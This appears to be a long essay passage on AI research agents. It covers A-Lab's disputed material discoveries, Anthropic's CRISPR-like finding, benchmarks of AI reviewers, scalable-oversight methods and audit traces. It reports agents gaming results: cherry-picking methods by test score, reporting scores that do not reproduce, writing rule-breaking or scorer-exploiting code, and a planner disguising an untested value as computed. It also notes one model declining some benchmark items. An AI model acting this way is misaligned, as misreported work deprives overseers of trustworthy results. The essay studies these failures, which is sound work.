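The experiments exposed failures well. Only 30 percent of the 353 recipes produced their target. Attempts to make one compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen kept producing a simpler, well-known one, LaMnO₃, which the calculations had rated as highly unstable. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that the calculated energy was probably wrong. Here a physical result corrected a specialist tool, much as King would expect.

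The successes were harder to interpret. When X-rays hit a powdered crystal, waves from successive layers of atoms reinforce each other only at certain angles:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, and 2θ is the angle by which the beam changes direction. The result is a pattern of peaks whose positions depend on the distances between layers and whose heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms.

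The database listed only ordered structures, in which each kind of atom has its own positions. Real crystals often have two metals mixed at random over the same positions. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to have magnesium and nickel in separate positions, so that alternate layers differ and the structure repeats every 4.20 ångströms. With X-rays of 1.54 ångströms, sin θ is 1.54 / (2 × 4.20), or 0.183, which puts a peak at 2θ = 21.1 degrees. If the metals mix at random, alternate layers are the same on average, so the X-rays they scatter at that angle cancel and the peak disappears.

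Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, pointed out that the peak was missing and also checked the composition. In a random mixture, the repeat distance falls roughly in proportion to the nickel content, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, which implies about 26 percent nickel, close to the recipe's 25 percent. So the laboratory had combined the right ingredients in the right amounts, but the product was a kind of mixture that chemists had studied for years.

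For some targets, the X-ray pattern could hardly have shown whether the A-Lab had made the intended compound. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 while an antimony atom has 51, so exchanging the two elements barely changes the pattern. The A-Lab reported making an ordered compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen whose predicted pattern is almost identical to that of a known disordered one. The measured pattern was good evidence that the lab had made one of these two compounds, but almost no evidence about which.

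Leeman and colleagues examined 36 claimed successes and found at least one problem in 35 of them. Some compounds had several.

| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

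They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, anyone who claims a new material has to check whether known materials could explain the pattern as well as the target does.

Gerbrand Ceder, a senior member of the A-Lab team, replied to an early version of this criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he published extra data to support the claimed syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyze the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

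The team later went further. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalyzed the other 40 patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, so the corrected paper reports 36 successes from 57 targets. (The critics' 36 is a different set, which left out partial successes and included two compounds that people had reground and reheated by hand.)

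The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The corrected paper accepts a partly disordered version of a target, so a random mixture of magnesium and nickel can count. The critics asked whether the laboratory had found something new, and often only the ordering could have made the material new. The two sides also read some patterns differently. The critics called half of the fits too poor to rely on, while the team says that each of its 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is present. The claim that the A-Lab made roughly what it set out to make now has decent support, including peer review of the reanalysis, but the claim that it made 41 new materials does not.

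Both sides reached these conclusions by rereading patterns that the laboratory had already recorded. The experiment had supplied the evidence, but people had to notice that it fitted another explanation. Misreadings can also affect the loop itself, because the A-Lab used its reading of each pattern to choose the next recipe. Szymanski and colleagues say the A-Lab usually identified the main compound correctly, which may be good enough for improving recipes. But an agent that misreads every result in the same way can keep experimenting without discovering its mistake.

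### Who framed the search for a CRISPR-like system?

Everyone agreed that people had chosen the A-Lab's targets. It is harder to say who framed the problem in a biological finding that Anthropic announced in September 2026. The finding concerns bacteria-infecting viruses whose DNA contains a long row of evenly spaced repeats next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists.

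*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's team gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Claude agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They planned their own tasks, reviewed each other's work and scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes. In the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, one agent noted repeats that it could make out "by eye". It went on to establish how many there were, check whether any known system matched and look for earlier descriptions in published papers. The agents filed 19 reports for people to review, including one on this system.

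Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that cells turn the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. The experiment supports the claim that the repeats do something, but it does not show what the system is for.

Some biologists objected to calling this a discovery. One argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The head of drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The objection to the word "discovery" seems fair, but noticing a pattern worth testing among so many candidates is still useful.

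A second dispute is over where the idea came from. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found the pattern. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) says he had described it in unpublished doctoral work, so an agent searching the published literature would not have found it. But according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them.

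Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's but didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Both accounts could be partly right. The agents may well have run for 21.5 hours without help, and the brief, as Constantin reports it, doesn't mention repeats. But people had already chosen the enzyme family and the database, which is a large part of problem framing. Bacteria often use reverse transcriptases to defend against viruses, so an expert could reasonably expect to find something interesting there. People also reviewed the reports and ran the laboratory tests. How much of the judgment was Claude's depends on why the team chose that brief, what else it had tried, and how it picked reports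 to follow up.

The laboratory result doesn't show who did the framing. Cells would make the same short RNAs whether the idea came from an agent, a scientist's hint or somebody else's unpublished thesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the Copenhagen team and the agents did find the pattern independently, their agreement is further evidence that the pattern is real, but it doesn't show who did the framing either.

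The same uncertainty affects a better-known success. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Before they published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days the agent ranked the team's answer first among five. Google DeepMind says Google confirmed that the agent had not seen the work. But Penadés already knew the answer when he wrote the question, and an expert's description of a problem can leave out the dead ends that took years to eliminate. A fairer test of framing would start from what the team knew at the beginning.

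### How many agents learn from an outside test?

Experiments can correct a planner only if it gets the results while it can still change its plan. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues looked for this in a sample of 24 research systems whose papers and released materials they had read closely. Nine ran a closed loop, using their results to decide what to do next. Seven of those loops only reran the work mechanically, and in an eighth, the developers claimed validation without an outside check. Only CAMEO, a 2020 system that chose its own measurements to explore materials, had external validation inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

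This count is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that language-model agents can't learn from experiments. The survey focused on computational research, where laboratory tests are rare, and its two coders agreed less about autonomy than about which materials developers had released. At most eight of the nine systems used language models. Even if those eight were a random sample, finding no validated loop among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 31 percent. The survey also mentions Robin, an agent that has used laboratory tests to help nominate drug candidates, so the count depends on which systems were sampled and how strictly the coders defined validation.

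Another limit is that CAMEO, like King's Adam, searched within a range of possibilities that people had set beforehand. Neither system had to choose that range, and a larger sample wouldn't change this.

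## Can reviewers tell good judgment from bad?

Before a laboratory spends months on an experiment, a reviewer has to decide whether the plan is worth carrying out. Increasingly the reviewer is another language model, because agents propose more plans than people can read. Drexler's open agency and ordinary supervision both depend on reviewers who can recognize a bad plan even when the planner presents it well.

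### One flaw in a plausible design

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell sound experiment designs from flawed ones. Its benchmark has 1,858 pairs of machine learning experiment designs. One design in each pair comes from a published paper, and the other is a copy with a single methodological flaw. The model reads the research question and both designs, then picks the sounder one.

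The designs come from 981 papers that leading conferences had chosen to showcase. A language model extracted the facts of an experiment, marked whatever the paper left unstated, and wrote a proposal of about 1,050 words. A model then planned a flaw and edited it in, typically changing 2 percent of the text. Further automated checks threw out a pair for any of these reasons:

- The altered design matched another experiment in the same paper.
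- A researcher could satisfy both descriptions by running one experiment.
- Nobody could have found the flaw without reading the paper.
- Odd wording gave the altered version away.

In the most common flaw, found in about a fifth of pairs, the experiment changes a second factor along with the one under test, so nobody can tell which caused the result. In another, the experiment measures something that doesn't match the claim, so even a correct measurement can't support it. Using a stability calculation to decide whether a variant is harmless would be an example.

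Each model judged every pair twice, in opposite orders, and got credit only if it picked the original both times. A model that always chose the first design would be right on half of the single presentations but score zero under this rule. Random guessing scores 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5).

Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored about 79 percent after Ebadian and colleagues used Opus 5's answers for the items Fable 5 declined to answer. With refusals counted as errors, Fable 5 scored 73.5 percent.

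These scores don't measure how often models misjudge real proposals. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had already solved in both orders, so the easiest flaws are missing. Some of the labels are also doubtful. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86 percent of the benchmark's pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. A perfect judge that had to guess on the rest would score about 90 to 93 percent. In most of the pairs they rejected, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but saw it as a legitimate alternative or a tradeoff. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be defensible disagreements like those among teams of human analysts.

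### Seeing the flaw and choosing it anyway

Models made many of the mistakes even though they could identify the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues looked at cases where a model chose correctly when the two designs were shown in one order but not the other. They had another model compare the first model's reasoning for the correct choice with a description of the flaw. In 85.5 percent of these cases, the reasoning had named the exact flaw. In one pair, a model called it a red flag that a design left certain failures out of its calculation. When it saw the designs in the other order, it praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect.

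The models also relied on misleading signs of quality. One model pointed out that an altered design leaked information about the answers, but still chose it because the leak was disclosed, while the original design didn't specify its procedure. Others chose a design because it followed common practice, or repeated the justification included in the altered design. Some described the published paper, supposedly from memory, and got it wrong.

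This is a problem when reviewing the work of planners, because their proposals tend to be detailed, conventional and well justified. For example, checking a variant's effect on the fold is common practice, and a planner can describe the procedure exactly.

Some of the errors could be avoided with more help. On a harder subset of 896 pairs, two models did better when the prompt told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. A real reviewer wouldn't have that information. But giving the model separate written critiques of each design also helped, even though the critiques didn't reveal that either design had been altered. It is probably worth having a reviewer list a plan's faults before deciding whether to approve it.

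Reviewers usually see one plan, without a near-identical version to compare it with. When models scored each design separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 was again the best, but it scored the original higher in only 68.8 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. If the scores of sound and flawed designs follow bell curves of equal width that overlap enough to produce this figure, a cutoff that rejected 80 percent of the flawed designs would also reject about 56 percent of the sound ones. Larger flaws would be easier to detect, but unrelated proposals differ in topic and style, which could make their scores harder to compare.

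### What running the code adds

A reviewer who can run an experiment's code doesn't have to rely on how convincing the text is. In the largest test so far, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the project, which Maier (2026) describes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees read only the text of each draft. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. An objection was therefore only 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one, so the editor could learn almost nothing from it about whether a draft was broken.

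A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120, so the referees could partly tell which criticisms mattered. Reading code also exposed problems that were not apparent from the text, such as a script in one submission that overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

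Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' but introduced far fewer new concepts. The evidence for greater rigor is weak because it comes from two Gemini models that rated papers by reading the text, and Maier notes that one laboratory accounted for the agents' entire overall advantage.

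Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested twelve AI reviewers. The table compares two setups of the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, reviewing 15 astrophysics papers with much the same instructions. In the second column, the model could also run code, read files and fetch cited papers.

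| Type of planted error | Found by the model alone | Found with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 79% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 55% | 71% |
| Citations | 21% | 27% |
| General, such as methods that don't match the results | 58% | 56% |

The tools helped most where a calculation could expose the error, and made no clear difference to general problems. With only about 45 errors of each type, small differences could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more than the tools. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out novelty and significance, so their results provide little evidence about whether an AI reviewer would notice that researchers had asked the wrong question.

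Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, included more of these broader judgments. They had four versions of a Claude agent review 72 data-analysis projects by graduate students, and compared these reviews with ones by other students, which the instructor had checked. The agents could run the code, and they found serious bugs that people had missed, such as an analysis that used simulated data in place of real data. But people raised 271 problems that all four versions missed, and 156 of those concerned the argument or the interpretation of results. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have overtaken, but interpretation was also the weakest part of the 936 studies. Maier reports that 68 percent of 552 abstracts with null results treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect.

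Missing information is especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. The narrow framing in the variant case was also an omission.

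Running code can also give false reassurance when it checks the wrong thing. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a Claude agent designed and ran studies of how well models audit code. One of the studies audited the wrong program for 384 readings. Every automated check passed because the checks confirmed only that the code was identical across conditions, and all the conditions used the same wrong program.

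### Predicting approval

Developers can train a model on decisions experts have already made, instead of asking a general model for its opinion. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journal prestige as the record of those decisions. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, reduced each article to a short pitch, and trained models to predict the tier from the pitch.

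Random guessing would score 25 percent. The best trained model scored 85.5 percent in psychology, the easiest field, and 55.0 percent in public administration, the hardest. In management, the best trained model scored 59.2 percent. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6 percent, and eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1 percent. The trained models tended to be more confident when they were right, so a user could send the uncertain cases to a person.

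This doesn't show that the models can judge soundness. Gong and colleagues removed the methods and results from every pitch, leaving only the research question and the theory, so the models couldn't tell whether a study supported its conclusion. The models learned which questions and theories prestigious journals tend to publish. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work rather than a measure of true quality.

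Zubeldia and colleagues' results also suggest that imitating reviewers isn't enough to catch errors. They tested two models much smaller than the leading ones, one trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences and the other built to review papers. Neither found more than 3 percent of the planted errors, even in machine learning. Their small size may explain most of the failure, but learning what reviews look like didn't make up for it.

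A model that predicts expert approval might still be useful for problem framing. If the questions that deserve attention depend partly on values, as Botvinick and Gershman think, a field's past choices are at least evidence of what its members value. A planner could use the model to flag when experts would probably find its question trivial.

The risk comes from using the score to decide which questions to pursue. A question can score low because it is pointless or because the field hasn't yet seen why it matters, and the score doesn't show which. Shechtman's crystal would probably have scored low. If many laboratories filtered their ideas through similar models, they would also strengthen the convergence that Bisht and colleagues found, because planners would keep proposing whatever journals had rewarded before.

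### How many errors do experts catch?

Human reviewers are a weak standard of comparison. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, peer review catches fewer errors than people assume. Reviewers also agree little about quality. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which agreement averaged 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The survey describes one audit of 340 statistical claims in which a person and an agent agreed on 86 percent. A third check of the disagreements found mistakes by both.

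Few experiments have measured how well people catch errors in agents' research. *DiscoveryAgent* planted errors in a paper about an agent's run and gave four reviewers an hour with the paper and the code. They reported 21 problems, but only one matched a planted error, an average of 0.25 per person. Four other reviewers, who could question an AI assistant with access to the run's records, found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. The groups were tiny, and some of the unmatched reports may have described real problems. The planted errors also misreported what the agent had done, so a reviewer could find them by checking the paper against the run's records. That check would not reveal a badly chosen research question.

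People may also notice an error without acting on it, and a reviewer's doubts don't help if the plan goes ahead anyway. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge whose output contained planted errors. They caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct outputs. But they changed only 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17 percent where it was right. Rating a video is different from reviewing a scientific plan, and an expert whose rating was already right had no reason to change it.

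Errors in agents' work may be unusually hard for people to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges, whether or not it is. Training removes the mistakes that people easily notice and leaves the rest. Developers can reduce this effect by training on outcomes that people don't judge, such as experimental results, but these are least available for choosing which questions to study.

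The problem gets worse when an agent produces many papers. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a visual display to help people decide which of an agent's papers to read. It maps 103 papers by topic, novelty, automated review score and recurring weaknesses. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but about three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the scores do little to separate them. The display also won't point people to flaws that the automated reviewer misses. Closely reading a random sample of the papers would show how often it misses them.

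### What scientists want to keep under their control

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, reports interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many were happy to hand over time-consuming work such as processing data, writing code and documenting procedures. They wanted to be able to check which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and which information it had accessed. Several already compared AI answers with the original publications, partly because they worried that tools might retrieve only studies that support a preferred hypothesis.

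Ai2 groups these concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. It concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how they work and how developers evaluate them. Seventeen people from an existing network of contacts can't represent all scientists, and the checks they want may not catch the most errors. But their interest in omitted sources fits Litvak's finding that omissions are the hardest errors to detect.

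Some interviewees also worried about losing the ability to check. One early-career biologist limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach later. If planners do most of the framing and interpretation, fewer people will get the practice they need to judge those steps.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing that ability directly. They focus mainly on AI companies, where staff increasingly approve research done by a model. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

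Under their proposal, independent auditors would study a piece of work, such as a completed experiment and its conclusions, and then question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people couldn't use AI during the meeting. Together they would have to show a thorough understanding of the design, the implementation and the process, and good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. If they failed, that work and any release that depended on it would stop until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything.

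Auditors could examine only a sample. If a team didn't understand 20 percent of its work, a random sample of 20 pieces would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one the team didn't understand. If the figure were 1 percent, the chance would be only 18 percent. Audits like this are therefore better at detecting a general decline in understanding than at finding a single dangerous mistake, which they would probably miss.

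In the variant case, an auditor might ask the geneticist which disease mechanisms the agent had ruled out. If the only answer was loss of stability, anyone who knew the other mechanisms would see the gap. But people can understand a plan thoroughly and still share its mistake. It also seems wrong to require less understanding of a science agent's findings than of its implementation, since so many errors occur when planners interpret correct results.

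### Supervising a planner that knows more than its reviewer

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2022 definition of it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Most proposals split a judgment that a person can't make into smaller ones that they can make, often with help from other AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues see progress in limited settings but know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

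The simplest method is to give the reviewer an AI critic. A geneticist who can't assess a stability calculation could ask the critic to list the ways a variant can cause disease and mark which ones the run tested. The geneticist would then only have to recognize that binding matters, which is easier. The higher detection rate in the DiscoveryAgent experiment and the benefit of separate critiques in *Tampered ML* give this approach some support. Its main weakness is that a critic with the same blind spot as the planner would leave binding off the list, and the geneticist might become more confident because the list looks complete.

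#### Process supervision

In process supervision, people or trained models judge each step of a model's work, and developers use those judgments to train the model or choose between its attempts. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, applied this to mathematics. People marked individual steps in solutions as right or wrong. A model trained on these marks selected a correct solution for 78 percent of test problems, compared with 72 percent for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

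A science agent's steps would include decisions. In the variant case, a biologist would mark narrowing the question as a mistake, accept the choice of stability predictor, and reject the conclusion. With enough examples, the planner might learn not to narrow questions this way. Training only on the final answer couldn't show which of these decisions had been wrong.

The main objection to process supervision is that a planner's decisions are usually harder to mark right or wrong than lines of algebra. The statistically trained reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study agreed only weakly about which analyses had major errors. Averaging many reviewers' marks would reduce random disagreement but keep any bias they share, and the planner would learn that bias. It might also learn to describe its steps in ways that reviewers like. Like any process check, process supervision also misses alternatives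 that the planner never considered.

#### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, so a judge who couldn't find the flaw alone can still follow an argument about it.

In the variant example, one system would defend testing only the fold, and the other would look for the most damaging objection. The second system might say that the protein works by attaching to a partner and that the calculation didn't include the partner. The judge can check the second point by looking at the inputs. Debate helps with problem framing here because it turns an unnoticed omission into a specific claim.

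Whether debate helps a judge depends on the task. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read. AI debaters could read the stories and quoted passages from them. The human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 60 percent without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, compared debate with judges answering directly on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to reveal, and found mixed results. Reviewing a scientific plan is often closer to the second situation, since the reviewer may have all the relevant facts and still weigh them badly.

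Lee and colleagues tried something similar in their test of AI reviewers. One of their four agents challenged each of its own criticisms and kept only those that survived. It raised 32.5 percent of the problems that people had found, compared with 32.3 percent for the simplest agent. Agreement with people isn't the same as quality, and one agent challenging its own points is a weak form of debate. But challenging existing criticisms does little to help an agent find problems it missed.

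The main objection is that a judge may reward persuasion. *Tampered ML* shows how easily this could happen, since models that had correctly named a flaw in a design argued for that design when its position changed. Running each debate in both orders would reveal some of this instability, but not a judge's consistent preference for whatever sounds more rigorous.

Debate also needs an opponent that can think of the objection. Suppose the opposing system misses seven out of ten framing errors because it shares the planner's blind spots, and the judge accepts a valid objection eight times out of ten. Debate would then correct 24 percent of the errors. A perfect judge would raise this only to 30 percent, while an opponent that missed half as many errors would raise it to 52 percent, even with the original judge. On these invented figures, developers would gain more from finding an opponent that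 shares fewer of the planner's blind spots than from improving the judge.

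## What records would make the planner's judgment legible

An opponent in a debate can attack only what it knows about a run, and most reviewers see only the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much the rest of the record helps by having a language model look for faults in research carried out by AI agents. The model correctly judged whether a project had a given fault 51 percent of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the trace and the code.

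### What an auditor can find in a trace

Luo and colleagues studied two open-source systems that automate machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both had to build a classifier that learns a hidden rule from rows of colored shapes, an invented task that no model could have met in training. The researchers looked for four faults:

- Choosing easy tests. The AI Scientist v2 could pick from 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty. It made 18 percent of its picks from the easiest level when it knew only the datasets' names, and 47 percent when it could also see how well earlier methods had scored. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list.
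- Training on the test data. Neither system did this. But both sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or made up their own, and didn't always mention it in the paper. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported perfect accuracy although the researchers had mislabeled at least a fifth of the test examples.
- Reporting only the more flattering of two measures. Luo and colleagues found no sign of this, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.
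- Trying several methods and choosing by test score. Both systems did this.

Choosing a method by its test score inflates the reported result. Suppose a researcher tries 20 methods on 1,000 test examples, and each method would be right 70 percent of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 72.7 percent by luck. To find out whether the systems choose this way, Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on every score, then reversed only the test scores. The experiment with the worst training and validation scores now had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the change, but picked it 49 percent of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 percent.

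When a paper presents only one of the methods an agent tried, the trace lists the others. The auditor's accuracy on this fault rose from 54 to 70 percent with the trace and the code. Deciding which test to use and which result to report is planner judgment, so the experiment is direct evidence that traces make some of that judgment visible.

The auditor had help that a real reviewer wouldn't have, because it knew which fault to look for and the researchers had planted examples of the faults that seldom or never occurred naturally. It also wrongly flagged 30 percent of the projects without the fault. If one project in five had a given fault, the auditor would correctly flag 16 projects in 100 and wrongly flag 24. Its flags would still be useful for deciding what a person should read. Given only the paper, it would flag 45 projects, nine of them correctly, which is no better than picking projects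 at random.

Later audits found related problems. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, ran The AI Scientist v2 on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then reran the programs it submitted. The reported score didn't reproduce in seven of 12 papers. Four of those papers gave the score of a different version of the program, usually a better one. One reported 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79.

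*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset and barely mentioned the practice, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. The choice of model matters a lot, however. In the paper's reanalysis of judgments from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of open research problems, checks that compared each paper with its code never failed for GPT-6 Astra, but failed 28 percent of the time for Claude Opus 5.5 and 56 to 84 percent of the time for six other models.

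### Links from claims to evidence

A trace can run to hundreds of thousands of words, so developers have begun building records that point reviewers to the relevant part. Google's Science One Framework, which Meng and colleagues call ScientistOne, does this claim by claim. Before writing any prose, the system drafts its claims and links each one to a line in a log, a score file or a reference. Ordinary code checks that the linked item exists and that the main score is right. A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggerations. After writing, the system compares the claims with their sources again, because rewording can change their meaning.

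In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched the log lines they cited, and most of the 12 mismatches came from errors in extracting the numbers. But the check allows a difference of 5 percent, so a paper could report an accuracy of 84 percent when the log has 81 and still pass.

Meng and colleagues also built an audit that works on any system's papers. It has four parts:

1. Rerun the code and see whether the reported score comes back.
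2. Look for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program.
3. Search scholarly databases for every reference.
4. Have language models judge whether the method section describes the code.

| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers with rule-breaking code | References that don't exist | Methods that match the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
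| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The comparison favors ScientistOne somewhat, because its developers ran the audit and had to adapt the other systems to these tasks. They warn that The AI Scientist v2's results on rule-breaking and on matching methods largely reflect a poor fit with the tasks. In ScientistOne's one failure, its paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. In their announcement of the system, Meng and Pfister use nearly the same phrase as an example of how the rival systems misdescribed their code.

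Evidence links expose the most literal errors of interpretation, where a sentence doesn't match a number or the code. In one DeepScientist paper, for example, the system treated a cost as a score where higher is better, so its worst result looked like its best. None of the four checks covers a paper's conclusions, though. An automated reviewer rejected nine of ScientistOne's 15 papers. Across all the systems, the reviewer's most common complaints were missing comparisons with published methods and a lack of tests on complete systems. Links between claims and evidence don't reveal these failures to run the right experiment.

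Links also can't expose an error that is repeated throughout the record. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a program checked whether the numbers in a report matched the results file and the run log. It flagged all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places. A language model that read the same material flagged 23 of those 25. The two checks work best together because the model sometimes flagged sound reports, which the program never did.

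### Graphs that trace each value to its source

A second kind of record tracks the inputs and settings of each calculation. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from the University of Michigan that computes the properties of materials with density functional theory. These calculations have many settings, and a bad one can make the result wrong without causing an error message.

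Each time the DREAMS planner calls a tool, it has to state the call's purpose and give a reason for every setting. For the most important settings, it must also cite the earlier result that each value came from. Code confirms that this result exists and has the stated value, and language models then judge the settings individually and together. The tool runs only if the call passes. The system stores the output under a permanent label with the reasons and sources attached, so the outputs form a graph. When the planner submits a report, another model traces each number back through everything that contributed to it. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes a further safeguard, in which the supervising model names in advance which results the report must include so that the agent can't leave out unfavorable ones.

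In one run, DREAMS studied how carbon monoxide attaches to a platinum surface. It first had to choose an energy cutoff, which controls how finely the calculation describes the electrons. Its tests went up to 80 rydbergs, but the energy was still changing. The planner tried to record 80 anyway by passing it through the calculator tool, first unchanged and then multiplied by 1.0, so that it would look like a computed value. A judging model rejected both attempts. After more objections, the planner ran a longer test, which gave a cutoff of 95 rydbergs. A judge later rejected the whole report because nobody had tested the amount of empty space above the surface. The planner then tested it and found that the original value was adequate.

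This kind of record shows tool selection in great detail. Without its safeguards, DREAMS came close to the right answer even though only 81 percent of its essential steps succeeded, so an outcome check could easily have missed the problems. The five judging models also did well on 145 test cases, approving between one and seven of the 83 fabricated or badly justified values and wrongly flagging between one and ten of the 62 legitimate ones. But the version with safeguards used about 13 times as many input tokens as the version without them.

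Wang, Huang and colleagues write that the safeguards don't establish that a result is physically correct. The safeguards also don't test whether the user needed the quantity that was calculated. In the variant case, every link in a value graph would be sound, from the protein sequence to the predicted structure to the 0.3 kcal/mol result.

### Ledgers of what a study supports

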